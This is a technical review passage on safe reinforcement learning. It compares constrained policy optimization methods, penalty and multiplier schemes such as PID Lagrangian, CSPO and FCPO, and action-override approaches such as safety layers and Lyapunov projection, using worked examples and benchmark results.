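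In one of their tests, an agent had to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. CPO and an off-policy method had the same cost rate, 0.11, but in the last third of training, the longest unsafe runs took up about 20% of an episode for CPO and 50% for the other method. The new measure can also be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian, which is TRPO with an adaptive penalty, scored best on it in that third by taking a short route through the forbidden region, even though its final cost was 9, against a limit of 5.

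### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms: PPO and TRPO trained on reward alone, versions of both with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps, and Doggo agents for 100 million. They ran each algorithm with three random seeds in each environment.

An agent could stay within the limit throughout training and still take 250,000 unsafe steps with Point or Car and 2.5 million with Doggo. That is acceptable in a simulator, but it shows how far the benchmark was from training on real hardware.

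To average results over different environments, Ray and colleagues scaled them so that ordinary PPO scores 1. For violation, they compared how far each algorithm's cost exceeded the limit:

violation = max(0, C − d) / (C of PPO − d)

If PPO ends with a cost of 75, which is 50 over the limit, a violation of 0.6 means a cost of 55 and a violation of 0.02 means a cost of 26. A run below the limit counts as 0 rather than as a negative number, so ordinary scatter around the limit produces a slightly positive average.

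These were the averages over all 18 environments at the end of training:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO kept most of PPO's return, but its excess over the cost limit was more than half of PPO's. The two Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of the return. They easily beat CPO under the ranking rule. Neither dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

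CPO is essentially TRPO with a cost limit, and adding the limit cut the average violation by about half. But CPO was designed to keep every policy near the limit, so it should have done far better.

The averages combine very different results for the three robots:

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian: return, violation | TRPO-Lagrangian: return, violation | CPO: return, violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.565, 0.014 | 1.005, 0.353 |
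| Car | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.374, 0.022 | 0.794, 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0, 0.021 | 0.054, 0.019 | 0.552, 1.065 |

With Doggo, CPO's final policies violated the limit slightly more than those of PPO, which does not account for cost. Excluding Doggo lowers CPO's average violation from 0.593 to about 0.36.

The Lagrangian methods met the limit with Doggo but earned almost no reward, so their low violation is unimpressive. Doggo was capable of the task, since ordinary PPO and TRPO learned to walk with it and scored high returns. The Lagrangian methods probably struggled because they had to learn to walk and to be careful at the same time. A clumsy robot that starts to move runs into things before it can reliably reach a goal, so it is penalized before it is rewarded, and hardly moving becomes the best policy it can find.

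Density also mattered: TRPO-Lagrangian's average return fell from 0.509 in the level 1 environments to 0.153 in the denser level 2 environments. A lower return is not necessarily a failure, because some of PPO's return came from driving through hazards, and the highest return possible within the limit is unknown.

The low violation scores apply only to the final policies, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that Lagrangian methods do not guarantee zero violations during learning.

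### Why CPO lost this time

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO, and infer that their environments are harder than those where it had succeeded. In his thesis, Achiam concludes more specifically that CPO predicted the cost wrongly. CPO limits this predicted cost, and the results indicated that it did so correctly, but the true cost was still too high.

The 2019 experiments did not isolate why bad predictions would hurt CPO more than an adaptive penalty, but one kind of error would produce the observed pattern. Suppose the cost is 45 and the limit is 25. CPO estimates that a small change to the policy will lower the cost by 20, but the change lowers it by only 2. CPO treats the limit as met and uses the rest of the trust region to increase the return. If that adds 2 to the cost, the cost in the next batch is 45 again. CPO then repeats the mistake, because it calculates its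 multiplier from scratch at every update and keeps no record of earlier failed predictions.

An adaptive multiplier corrects for this error without detecting it, because it depends on the measured cost. It keeps rising for as long as the agent is over the limit, even if the algorithm's estimate of how strongly cost responds to each change is wrong. The multiplier's slow accumulation made it react late in Ant-Circle, but it is an advantage when the predictions are unreliable.

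Achiam and colleagues had found this kind of error in 2017, when CPO overestimated the effect of policy changes on cost.

CPO also has no safety margin. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), which proposes a trust region that shrinks in the direction of the limit, points out that CPO's cost constraint takes effect only when the update reaches the limit. Any prediction error there can push the agent over it. This explains small overshoots, but not why CPO stayed so far above the limit.

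Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor, which had supplied a margin in 2017, so their comparison isn't a direct replication. The omission probably doesn't fully explain the different result, because CPO had nearly satisfied the limit without the predictor in both ant tasks. But the predictor may matter more in Safety Gym, where the robot has several kinds of objects to anticipate and the cost is 0 until contact. Running CPO with and without the predictor on Safety Gym would have shown how much the omission mattered.

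The tasks and the data differed too. Safety Gym rearranges its hazards in every episode, unlike the fixed strip in Circle, so both the future cost of an action and the average cost of a policy are harder to estimate. A batch for Point or Car held only 30 episodes, compared with about 200 full-length ones for the ant in 2017. If cost varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, the batch average would typically be off by about 5, a fifth of the limit. CPO acts on each estimate immediately, while a slowly changing multiplier averages the noise over many updates.

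Later evidence supports the idea that the ranking depends on the task. Eckel and colleagues ran both methods on a descendant of the Circle task, with a cost limit of 25. CPO finished with a return of 35.5 and a cost of 13, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 19.8 and a cost of 75. On the Goal task with the Point robot, both methods exceeded the limit, CPO with a cost of 43 and TRPO-Lagrangian with 27. These results match CPO's earlier win on the first kind of task in 2017 and its loss on the second in 2019. The evidence is only suggestive, since each average covers three seeds and both methods had negative returns on the Goal task, a sign that neither had learned it.

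### What three seeds and hand tuning leave open

With only three seeds per environment, one unlucky run can change the order of two algorithms in that environment. The main result is more reliable because it uses 54 runs per algorithm. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between violations of 0.593 and 0.018, but it could easily explain the gap between 0.018 and 0.026. The results therefore give no good reason to consider TRPO-Lagrangian safer than PPO-Lagrangian.

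Tuning is the bigger worry, because extra seeds don't help if an algorithm has the wrong settings in every run. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand until performance was reasonable, and they caution that the results do not show the best each class can do. Bias against CPO seems unlikely, since Joshua Achiam worked on both CPO and Safety Gym. But the 2017 study tried only two learning rates for its adaptive penalty, so some of the reversal may come from better tuning of that method in 2019.

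The result also depends on a limit of 25. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the limit to 0 on Safety Gym tasks, and the Lagrangian methods trained so unstably that they could not reach a reasonable reward. The 2019 ranking is therefore best read as a historical result about particular implementations under a fairly lenient limit. It established that a simple adaptive penalty was a serious alternative to CPO, and that CPO was not reliable despite its theory.

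### Learning from accidents without repeating them

None of the five algorithms stored old experience, and Ray and colleagues saw this as a basic limit on training safety. A learner has to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them if it has neither a replay buffer (a store of past experience it can train on again) nor a model of its environment. The researchers therefore considered memory-based and model-based methods particularly interesting for future work.

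A model-based agent learns to predict how its environment will behave, then practises on those predictions, where a collision harms nobody. Early evidence for this approach was good. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) introduced one such agent, LAMBDA, and tested it on the six environments that Ray and colleagues recommend for researchers with little computing power. It was the only agent in the comparison to meet the limit in all six. It also learned the easier Goal task with Doggo in 2 million steps, a fiftieth of the 2019 training budget. At a cost rate of 0.025, training would involve 50,000 unsafe steps instead of 2.5 million.

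The evidence that remembering past accidents makes training safer is weaker. Eckel and colleagues found that off-policy methods with replay buffers were not consistently safer during training than on-policy methods. On the descendant of Circle, the three methods with buffers had cost rates between 0.18 and 0.33, compared with 0.05 for CPO and 0.17 for TRPO-Lagrangian. The algorithms also differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that replay buffers cause accidents. But a buffer only lets the agent train on old accidents, and the agent may still learn from them too slowly, or give too much weight to reward, to avoid the next one.

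## From 2020: better control of the penalty

In the Safety Gym experiments, the adaptive penalty was the simplest method that came close to meeting a cost limit. However, its multiplier rises too late to prevent a violation and stays high after the violation has ended. Most later on-policy methods try to fix this by changing how the multiplier is updated or how the policy responds to cost.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

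The ordinary update makes the multiplier proportional to a running total of excess cost. Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01, and four consecutive batches have costs of 35, 30, 25 and 20. The excesses are 10, 5, 0 and −5, so the running total is 10, 15, 15 and 10, and the multiplier is 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. The penalty is as heavy at a cost of 20, which is under the limit, as it was at 35.

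The agent therefore keeps sacrificing reward longer than it needs to. Then the total falls, the penalty becomes too light, and the cost rises above the limit again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports such swings or overshoots in most of the Safety Gym environments it tested. In one of them, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Engineers know this pattern from badly tuned *integral control*, in which a controller responds only to accumulated error.

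A stripped-down version of their analysis shows where the swings come from. Let the policy have a single weight x, let its cost equal x, and let r(x) be its return. Training moves x at the rate r′(x) − λ, and the multiplier moves at the rate α(x − d). Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + k x′ + α(x − d) = 0, where k = −r″(x)

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The multiplier's step size α is the stiffness, and k is the friction. Friction comes only from the curvature of the return. In the earlier example with two actions, the return was a straight line, so there was no friction and the policy kept swinging between its extremes.

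### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

The remedy is to let the multiplier respond to the current excess as well as to the total. If λ also contains β(x − d), its rate of change gains a term βx′, and the equation becomes

x″ + (k + β) x′ + α(x − d) = 0

The new term is pure friction. Stooke and colleagues add one more term, for a rising cost, and get the standard PID rule of control engineering (proportional, integral, derivative):

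λ = max(0, K_P × (C − d) + K_I × I + K_D × max(0, C − C_previous))

Here I is the running total of C − d, never allowed below zero, and the three K's are gains that the designer chooses. Setting K_P and K_D to zero brings back the ordinary multiplier. With K_I at 0.01 and K_P at 0.02, the four batches above look like this:

| Cost | Excess | Running total | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional term |
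|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 5 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 20 | −5 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The penalty is now heaviest at the first violation and disappears once the cost is safely below the limit. The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term is zero when the cost is exactly at the limit. Only the accumulated total can then hold the multiplier at the level that keeps the cost there.

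The derivative term can penalise the agent before it breaks the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost rises from 10 to 18 and then to 24. An ordinary multiplier that starts at zero stays there, because the agent has not yet broken the limit. With the derivative term, and with K_P at 0.02 and K_D at 0.05, the multiplier rises to 0.26 and then 0.28, so the agent is already penalised for cost as it approaches the limit. The term ignores falling costs, so it never speeds up a return to risky behaviour. It is also sensitive to noise, so Stooke and colleagues smooth it and compare each cost with the one 15 updates earlier.

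A multiplier that moves quickly can make policy updates too large. If λ jumps from 0 to 9, the gradient of reward minus λ times cost can become ten times as large, and a single update of that size can wreck the policy. Dividing the whole gradient by 1 + λ limits its size. Reward and cost each have a weight of 50% at λ = 1, and their weights are 10% and 90% at λ = 9.

A second rescaling deals with the units of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the right multiplier also grows tenfold, and gains that worked before become too small. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives the two equal influence. They tested this on the Goal task with the Point robot, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three runs learned very differently without the rescaling, but their learning curves were nearly identical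 once it was applied. This removes much of the guesswork that makes penalties hard to transfer from one task to another.

### PID on Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues added their rule to PPO and varied the integral gain across several orders of magnitude in four environments, with four runs per setting. The cost limits were 25 for Point in the easier Goal task, 50 for Car in the easier Button task, 50 for Doggo in the harder Goal task and 200 for Doggo in the easier Button task. They measured the total cost above the limit over all of training. Unlike the cost rate, this measure ignores cost below the limit.

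Adding a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 reduced the total excess in all four environments whenever the integral gain was below 0.1. In the harder Goal task with Doggo, proportional control removed most of the swings at integral gains above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to about 0.1. A designer may therefore still get a good result with an integral gain that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, which is probably the method's most useful property.

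A high integral gain can also stop the swings without any proportional term. But in the Button task with Doggo, an integral gain of 0.1 made the weight on cost jump back and forth between its extremes, which reduced the long-term return. With a gain of 0.001 plus a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the agent could keep learning the task. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot. When the researchers raised the cost limit for Point from 10 to 35 midway through training, derivative control also made the cost rise more gradually to the new level.

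The comparison within the paper is fair, because the ordinary multiplier ran with the same network and the same rescaling by 1 + λ. It is weaker evidence about the worst failure of 2019, when agents with an adaptive penalty and a limit of 25 hardly moved Doggo. The Doggo tests of PID used limits of at least 50.

### Projecting onto the limit: PCPO

CPO handles reward and cost in a single step, and needs a separate recovery step when the policy is too far over the limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCPO, which splits the update in two. PCPO first takes the step TRPO would take, ignoring cost. If the predicted cost is then over the limit, PCPO moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within it.

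The earlier example with two weights shows the difference. Only the first weight affects cost, the limit is 25, and the trust region allows steps of length up to 1.

| Current cost | CPO: step, change in return, new cost | PCPO: step, change in return, new cost |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | (0.8, 0.6), +5, 23.8 | (0.8, 0.6), +5, 23.8 |
| 25 | (0, 1), +3, 25 | (0, 0.6), +1.8, 25 |
| 25.6 | (−0.6, 0.8), 0, 25 | (−0.6, 0.6), −0.6, 25 |
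| 26.5 | (−1, 0), −4, 25.5 | (−1.5, 0.6), −4.2, 25 |

At the limit, PCPO gains less per update than CPO, because most of its first step changes a weight that the projection then moves back. Starting from 26.5, it reaches the limit in one update, whereas CPO needs two. But that step is 1.6 long, well outside the region where the predictions are reliable, and PCPO has no line search to catch a bad step. Accordingly, its worst-case guarantee matches CPO's when the old policy meets the limit, but gets looser the further the old policy is above it.

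Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle and Gather and on two traffic simulations. In one, the agent controls traffic lights and must not keep any light red for more than 7 seconds at a time. In the other, it must steer automated cars through a bottleneck without delaying human drivers for too long. Across all tasks, they report 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. At equal reward, PCPO had 66 times less violation than CPO in Circle with the point agent and 15 times less in Gather.

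These effects are large, but each is based on five runs, and the trust region was a hundred times smaller than in the original CPO experiments. Such a small trust region should suit PCPO because it limits the size of the first step. PCPO lost its advantage in the later tests described below, which used a larger trust region.

### First-order updates: FOCOPS and CUP

CPO and PCPO both need approximate products with the inverse of the huge matrix H. FOCOPS, the 2020 method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross, avoids H altogether. It first solves CPO's problem as if the policy could be any rule whatever, not just one that the network can represent. The solution has a simple form, which *CSPO* sets out in a review of rival methods:

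new probability ∝ old probability × exp((A − λ A_C) / μ)

A and A_C are the reward and cost advantages, λ is the multiplier on cost, and μ controls how far the policy moves. Suppose the robot in front of a hazard drives ahead half the time and turns away the other half. Driving ahead has a reward advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +5, and turning away has −2 and −5. With μ = 10, a multiplier of 0.2 raises the probability of driving ahead to 55%, and a multiplier of 0.6 lowers it to 45%. FOCOPS then trains the network to match these probabilities with ordinary gradient steps. The cost multiplier still changes gradually, so the lag remains.

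*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) introduces CUP, which keeps PCPO's two steps but carries them out with first-order gradients. The first step maximises the reward advantage minus a penalty on KL divergence. The second looks for the nearest policy whose predicted cost plus a multiple of the KL divergence stays within the limit. The KL term in the second step acts as a safety margin that widens as the policy changes more. CPO's theory included a similar margin, but its practical algorithm left it out.

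### Penalties and barriers: P3O and IPO

A fixed price on every unit of cost cannot single out the right policy, so P3O, from 2022, charges only for predicted cost above the limit:

reward objective − κ × max(0, predicted cost − d)

In the example with two actions, p is the probability of the costly action, and its limit is 0.25. With κ = 1, the penalized objective rises by 0.6 per unit of p below the limit and falls by 0.4 per unit above it. The best policy therefore has p = 0.25 exactly, as it does for every κ above 0.6. Mathematicians call this an *exact penalty*.

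However, κ must be at least as large as the correct multiplier, which nobody knows in advance. Choosing a very large κ to be safe makes the objective fall steeply beyond the cost limit. At κ = 20, the slope changes from +0.6 to −19.4 at the limit, so a small error in the measured cost can reverse the update and make it about thirty times as strong.

IPO, from 2020, uses a barrier instead. It adds the term (1/t) × log(d − C) to the objective. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit from below, which keeps the policy some distance from the limit. In the two-action example, the best p is 0.17 with t = 20 and 0.23 with t = 100, so the agent gives up some of the reward that the limit would allow. A larger t narrows the margin but makes the barrier steeper. More basically, as Stooke and colleagues point out, the logarithm is undefined when the cost is over the limit,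 and a randomly initialised agent may start there.

### A penalty that acts before the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, repair that defect. (They also shorten the name of their method to PCPO, though it is unrelated to the projection method of 2020.) Write g for predicted cost minus the limit. Their penalty is

−(1/τ) × log(−g) when g ≤ −1/τ²

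and beyond that point it continues as a straight line with slope τ. It therefore has a value for every policy, including unsafe ones.

The slope of the penalty acts as the multiplier. With τ = 2, the slope is 0.05 when the cost is 10 below the limit, 0.5 when it is 1 below, and 2 when it is 0.25 below or anywhere higher. The pressure to reduce the cost therefore increases before the policy violates the limit. As in P3O, the maximum slope must exceed the correct multiplier, or the policy will settle at a cost above the limit.

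The method also gives the agent a bonus near the limit for actions that strongly affect cost. The formula uses the size of the cost advantage but not its sign, so taken literally it would reward dangerous actions as much as careful ones. In the preprint, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) specify that the bonus applies only when the policy is moving towards lower cost.

The experiments used four simulated robots that earn reward for moving and incur cost for moving too fast. The cost limit for each robot was half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent. The table compares the preemptive penalty with TRPO-Lagrangian and with the competing method that earned the most reward among those whose average cost met the limit. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over six seeds.

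| Robot (limit) | Preemptive: return | Best rival within the limit: return | Preemptive: cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342 ± 59 | 1,150 ± 58 | 239 ± 3 | 259 ± 40 |
| Walker (333) | 3,572 ± 271 | 2,785 ± 543 | 313 ± 18 | 295 ± 61 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752 ± 228 | 3,469 ± 47 | 449 ± 8 | 467 ± 110 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747 ± 167 | 3,373 ± 257 | 432 ± 16 | 515 ± 294 |

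The returns are 8% to 28% higher, but only the gain for Hopper clearly exceeds the spread between seeds. The intervals overlap for Walker and HalfCheetah and are barely separate for Ant. The steadier cost is much more impressive, with intervals 3 to 18 times narrower than those of TRPO-Lagrangian. A single training run with the preemptive penalty is therefore far more likely to end at the cost the designer wanted.

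It is harder to judge how much of this is new, because the main comparison leaves out PID control, the obvious alternative for preventing overshoot. The paper also states that its method's cumulative violations fall below those of Lagrangian methods by a gap that grows without bound. If violations count only cost above the limit, this can be true only when the Lagrangian method never stops exceeding that limit.

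### CSPO: how far away is the limit?

Ten units of excess cost may be easy or hard to remove. If a small change to the network's weights lowers the cost sharply, a strong penalty will overshoot, and if the cost hardly responds, a weak penalty will take many updates. *CSPO* (June 2026), by Ayoub Belouadah, Sylvain Kubler and Yves Le Traon, measures this with the gradient of the cost. To a first approximation, the distance from the current weights to the limit is the excess g divided by the gradient's length. CSPO uses this to set an effective multiplier:

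λ + α × max(0, g) / (length of the cost gradient)²

λ follows the ordinary update, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that the correction aims to remove. Suppose the cost is 5 over the limit and α is 0.3. If the gradient has length 2, the limit is 2.5 away and the correction adds 0.375 to the multiplier. If the gradient has length 10, the limit is only 0.5 away and the correction adds 0.015. Taken alone, either correction would lower the cost by about 1.5. Once the policy is within the limit the correction vanishes, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

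This is close to PID control. The second term is proportional, is active only above the limit, and has a gain that adjusts to the steepness of the cost.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine tasks, using five seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. One of these methods, APPO (2023), also adds a term for the current excess but does not adjust it for steepness. The table covers three tasks that show the range of outcomes. Each cell gives the return with its 95% interval, then the cost.

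| Method | Ant | Hopper | Goal with Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 ± 92; 24.3 | 607 ± 475; 22.6 | 21.8 ± 2.4; 22.0 |
| PID | 3,190 ± 69; 25.3 | 1,579 ± 352; 21.4 | 6.4 ± 3.2; 25.1 |
| CPO | 3,056 ± 82; 19.6 | 1,639 ± 102; 28.1 | 22.6 ± 0.4; 26.9 |
| PCPO (2020) | 1,729 ± 227; 18.5 | 1,113 ± 520; 22.5 | 19.8 ± 1.3; 27.1 |
| IPO | 3,124 ± 99; 26.6 | 186 ± 9; 27.1 | 23.4 ± 0.8; 27.5 |
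| APPO | 2,961 ± 92; 24.5 | 1,230 ± 306; 23.6 | 23.1 ± 0.4; 24.3 |
| CSPO | 3,232 ± 85; 24.5 | 1,692 ± 70; 7.1 | 23.8 ± 0.8; 23.7 |

CSPO's gains in return are mostly small. Its return interval is clearly above that of plain PPO-Lagrangian on only one of the nine tasks, Hopper. On HalfCheetah its return was 2,008, well below the 2,871 reached by FOCOPS, which also met the limit.

The gains in recovery time are much larger. After a violation with the Ant robot, CSPO took an average of 5.2 epochs of 20,000 steps each to get back under the limit, compared with 14.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. In the Goal task with Point, the figures were 3.1 and 7.1. CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, and on seven of them the difference was larger than the spread between seeds. CSPO didn't always have fewer violations, though. In the Button task with Point, it averaged 104 and PPO-Lagrangian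 averaged 83.

APPO recovered almost as fast as CSPO on most tasks and faster on three, including Ant, where it took 4.6 epochs. Most of the speed therefore seems to come from responding to the current excess, as Stooke and colleagues proposed in 2020, and less from adjusting for steepness.

Among the older methods, PCPO earned little more than half of CPO's return on Ant, which is consistent with its tendency to give up reward near the limit. IPO finished above the limit on eight of the nine tasks despite its barrier, perhaps because the barrier acts on noisy estimates of the cost.

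PID recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on most tasks and did well with the walking robots, but it got very little reward in the navigation tasks. Poorly chosen gains seem the most likely cause, since Stooke and colleagues had set theirs by hand for a larger network with a memory. A later comparison of multiplier rules examines such choices directly in 2,480 runs.

### FCPO: a penalty inside a trust region

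*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines P3O's exact penalty with a trust region that limits KL divergence. The penalty lets the algorithm start from any policy, safe or not, so it needs no separate recovery step. The trust region is meant to keep the steep penalty from destabilising the policy.

To avoid the sharp corner in the penalty, FCPO introduces an extra variable for the gap between predicted cost and the limit, and then updates three things in turn:

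1. the policy, using PPO's clipped objective plus a squared term for the current excess
2. the extra variable, for which the best value has an exact formula
3. the multiplier

Working through the last two steps gives a simple result. Together they amount to

λ ← min(σ, max(0, λ + ρ × g))

where σ is the weight of the exact penalty and ρ is a step size. This is the ordinary multiplier update with a ceiling. The squared term in the first step supplies the response to the current excess, and Sun and colleagues themselves note that the combination contains an implicit PID controller.

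The ceiling may also explain why the choice of σ hardly matters in the tests. As long as λ stays below σ, changing σ has no effect on this update. The humanoid robot's return, for example, stayed between 6,452 and 6,539 with σ set to 5, 10, 20 and 40.

Their theorem guarantees that violations never increase, whatever the starting policy, but only for an idealised algorithm whose worst-case error terms would again make the steps tiny. The practical version replaces those terms with PPO's clipping, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

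FCPO had the highest average return on all eight tasks in the paper's main comparison and kept its cost within the limit of 25 on six. On the other two, Point Goal and Car Goal, its costs were 29.8 and 31.4. PID again did poorly on these two tasks, with returns of 9.4 and 12.2 compared with FCPO's 21.3 and 24.0, and P3O's returns were close to zero.

In this comparison, Sun and colleagues trained each method with one seed and evaluated the finished policy with ten others. The stated spreads therefore measure how much a single policy varies from test to test, but they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. FCPO's lead of 4% over CPO with the humanoid robot, 6,620 against 6,388, is many times larger than the stated spread of about 5, but it could still come from a lucky training run. So could its lead of less than 2% over PID with HalfCheetah.

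The gap between FCPO and its rivals was much larger on Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot. FCPO earned 147, while no rival earned more than 45. Returns on this task can vary widely between seeds (CSPO's was 91 ± 56 over five), so luck may have played a part. But a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the gap, because FCPO finished between 125 and 127 with all four values in the separate test of penalty weights.

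## 2016 to 2021: replacing dangerous actions before they are carried out

Cost limits and penalties change a policy only between batches. In the 2019 Safety Gym experiments, Point and Car agents took 30,000 steps between updates, and nothing stopped the policy from steering them into a hazard in that time. The second family of methods checks each action before the agent takes it and *overrides* any that looks dangerous by substituting another.

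Overriding a dangerous action requires a way to detect the danger and a safe action to use instead. An agent that has just started learning has neither, so the designer usually has to supply something in advance.

### Intrinsic fear

The earliest of these methods predicts danger but does not replace the agent's actions. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) tried to stop agents from forgetting their accidents. They used DQN, an off-policy algorithm that trains a neural network by Q-learning on experience stored in a replay buffer. A buffer of limited size eventually drops old accidents. Keeping all the experience does not solve the problem, because accidents become a tiny share of the data once the agent rarely has them.

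They demonstrated this with a toy game in which a player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes past the top. A DQN agent first learns to stay back from the edge, but with further training its policy collapses into always moving uphill, and it falls again.

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the *fear model*, with two stores of its own. After each catastrophe, the last k states before it go into a danger store, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe store. The network learns to tell the two apart, using equal numbers of samples from each. Its output F(s), between 0 and 1, lowers the target that Q-learning aims for:

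target = reward + max Q(next state, next action) − λ × F(next state)

Here λ is a fixed weight. The penalty remains after the accident itself has left the replay buffer.

Equal sampling ensures that the model learns from rare dangerous states, but it also means that F is not a true probability. If 1% of stored states are dangerous, a perfectly trained model gives a score of 0.92 to states that precede catastrophe 10% of the time, which errs on the side of caution.

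The choice of k also matters. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, k = 5 sometimes failed because the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues raised k to 20. On the hill, where k = 5 gives enough warning, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 attempts.

On three Atari games, agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than plain DQN agents. But they were no safer in Seaquest, where they lost lives at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often without a fear model, and this did not improve on DQN. That may help explain why replay buffers did not reliably make training safer in the comparison by Eckel and colleagues. An agent seems to need to learn which states lead up to an accident, not just store the accident.

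The designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it happens, but the danger store is empty until the agent has experienced a catastrophe.

### The safety layer

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) aimed for zero violations, including during learning. It targeted physical systems such as data-centre cooling, where a sensor reading must stay below a limit and responds smoothly to the agent's actions.

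Before reinforcement learning begins, the agent takes random actions for 1,000 episodes. A small neural network uses these data to learn how each part of an action changes the reading:

next reading ≈ c + g·a

Here c is the current reading, a is the action, and g is a list of sensitivities that the network calculates from the state. Once learning starts, the *safety layer* takes the action u that the policy chose and finds the nearest action whose predicted reading is within the limit C:

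minimise ½‖a − u‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

The solution takes only a few arithmetic operations:

λ = max(0, (c + g·u − C) / (g·g))

a = u − λg

Suppose the reading is 0.7, the limit is 0.9, g is (0.3, 0.1) and the policy chooses (1, 0). The predicted reading is 1.0, which is 0.1 too high. Dividing this excess by g·g, which is also 0.1, gives a λ of 1. The layer subtracts λg from the action, changing it to (0.7, −0.1) and lowering the predicted reading to 0.9. If the predicted reading for the policy's action is already within the limit, λ is 0 and the action stays the same. With several limits, the layer assumes that only one constrains the action at a time and corrects for the one with the largest λ.

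Dalal and colleagues added the layer to DDPG, an off-policy algorithm whose policy outputs a single action instead of probabilities. They tested it on two tasks with a ball that must stay inside a box and two with a spaceship that must not touch the walls. Across ten seeds per task, agents with the layer had no violations, while agents penalized for approaching the boundary had many at all six penalty distances tried. In the spaceship tasks, only agents with the layer learned to reach the target, because a crash ended the episode and the others crashed too often.

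The count of zero violations excludes pretraining, when each random episode ended at a time limit or a violation, so there could have been up to 1,000 violations per task. It also covers only evaluation episodes, which alternated with the training episodes. Dalal and colleagues argue that a real plant would often have existing logs to learn from and a cautious backup controller to take over near the limit.

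Their experiments also showed that predictions that are accurate on average do not guarantee safety, and that varied experience mattered more. When they repeated one random action throughout each pretraining episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the layer worked less well.

The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it cannot protect a heavy vehicle that is already moving too fast to stop in time. The experiments allowed for momentum by setting the limits slightly inside the real boundaries. The layer also needs a reading that changes as danger approaches. Safety Gym's cost signal gives no advance warning, so a designer would have to provide one, such as the distance to the hazard.

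### Lyapunov projection

An action can be harmless now and still lead to an accident twenty steps later. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by turning the limit on total cost into a separate limit for each state. They use a *Lyapunov function*, a tool that engineers use to prove that a system is stable. Here, L(s) works as a cost allowance for the rest of the episode. The allowance in the starting state must be no more than the cost limit d, and every state must satisfy

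expected cost now + γ × expected L(next state) ≤ L(s)

Each step's cost therefore cannot exceed the drop in the allowance. Adding up the steps shows that the expected total discounted cost cannot exceed the starting allowance, which is at most d.

Finding a suitable L is the hard part, as *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) points out. Chow and colleagues construct it from a policy that is already feasible, by taking that policy's expected future cost and adding a little extra at each step. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, use the same extra in every state:

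extra = (1 − γ) × (d − current policy's cost)

With γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 and a current cost of 15, the extra is 0.1. In each state, the new policy may choose actions that raise expected future cost by at most 0.1 above that of the current policy. Over many steps, these increases can total the 10 units still available. If the current policy is exactly at the limit, the new policy may choose only actions that are no more costly.

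The 2018 method assumed a finite number of actions. The 2019 paper extended it to continuous actions in two ways. One projects the network's weights and is almost the same as CPO without the line search. The other corrects each action, much like the safety layer:

λ = max(0, (g·(u − b) − extra) / (g·g))

a = u − λg

Here b is the action the current policy would take, and g is now the sensitivity of *long-run* cost to the action. (The paper prints a plus sign in the second formula, but solving the minimisation gives a minus.)

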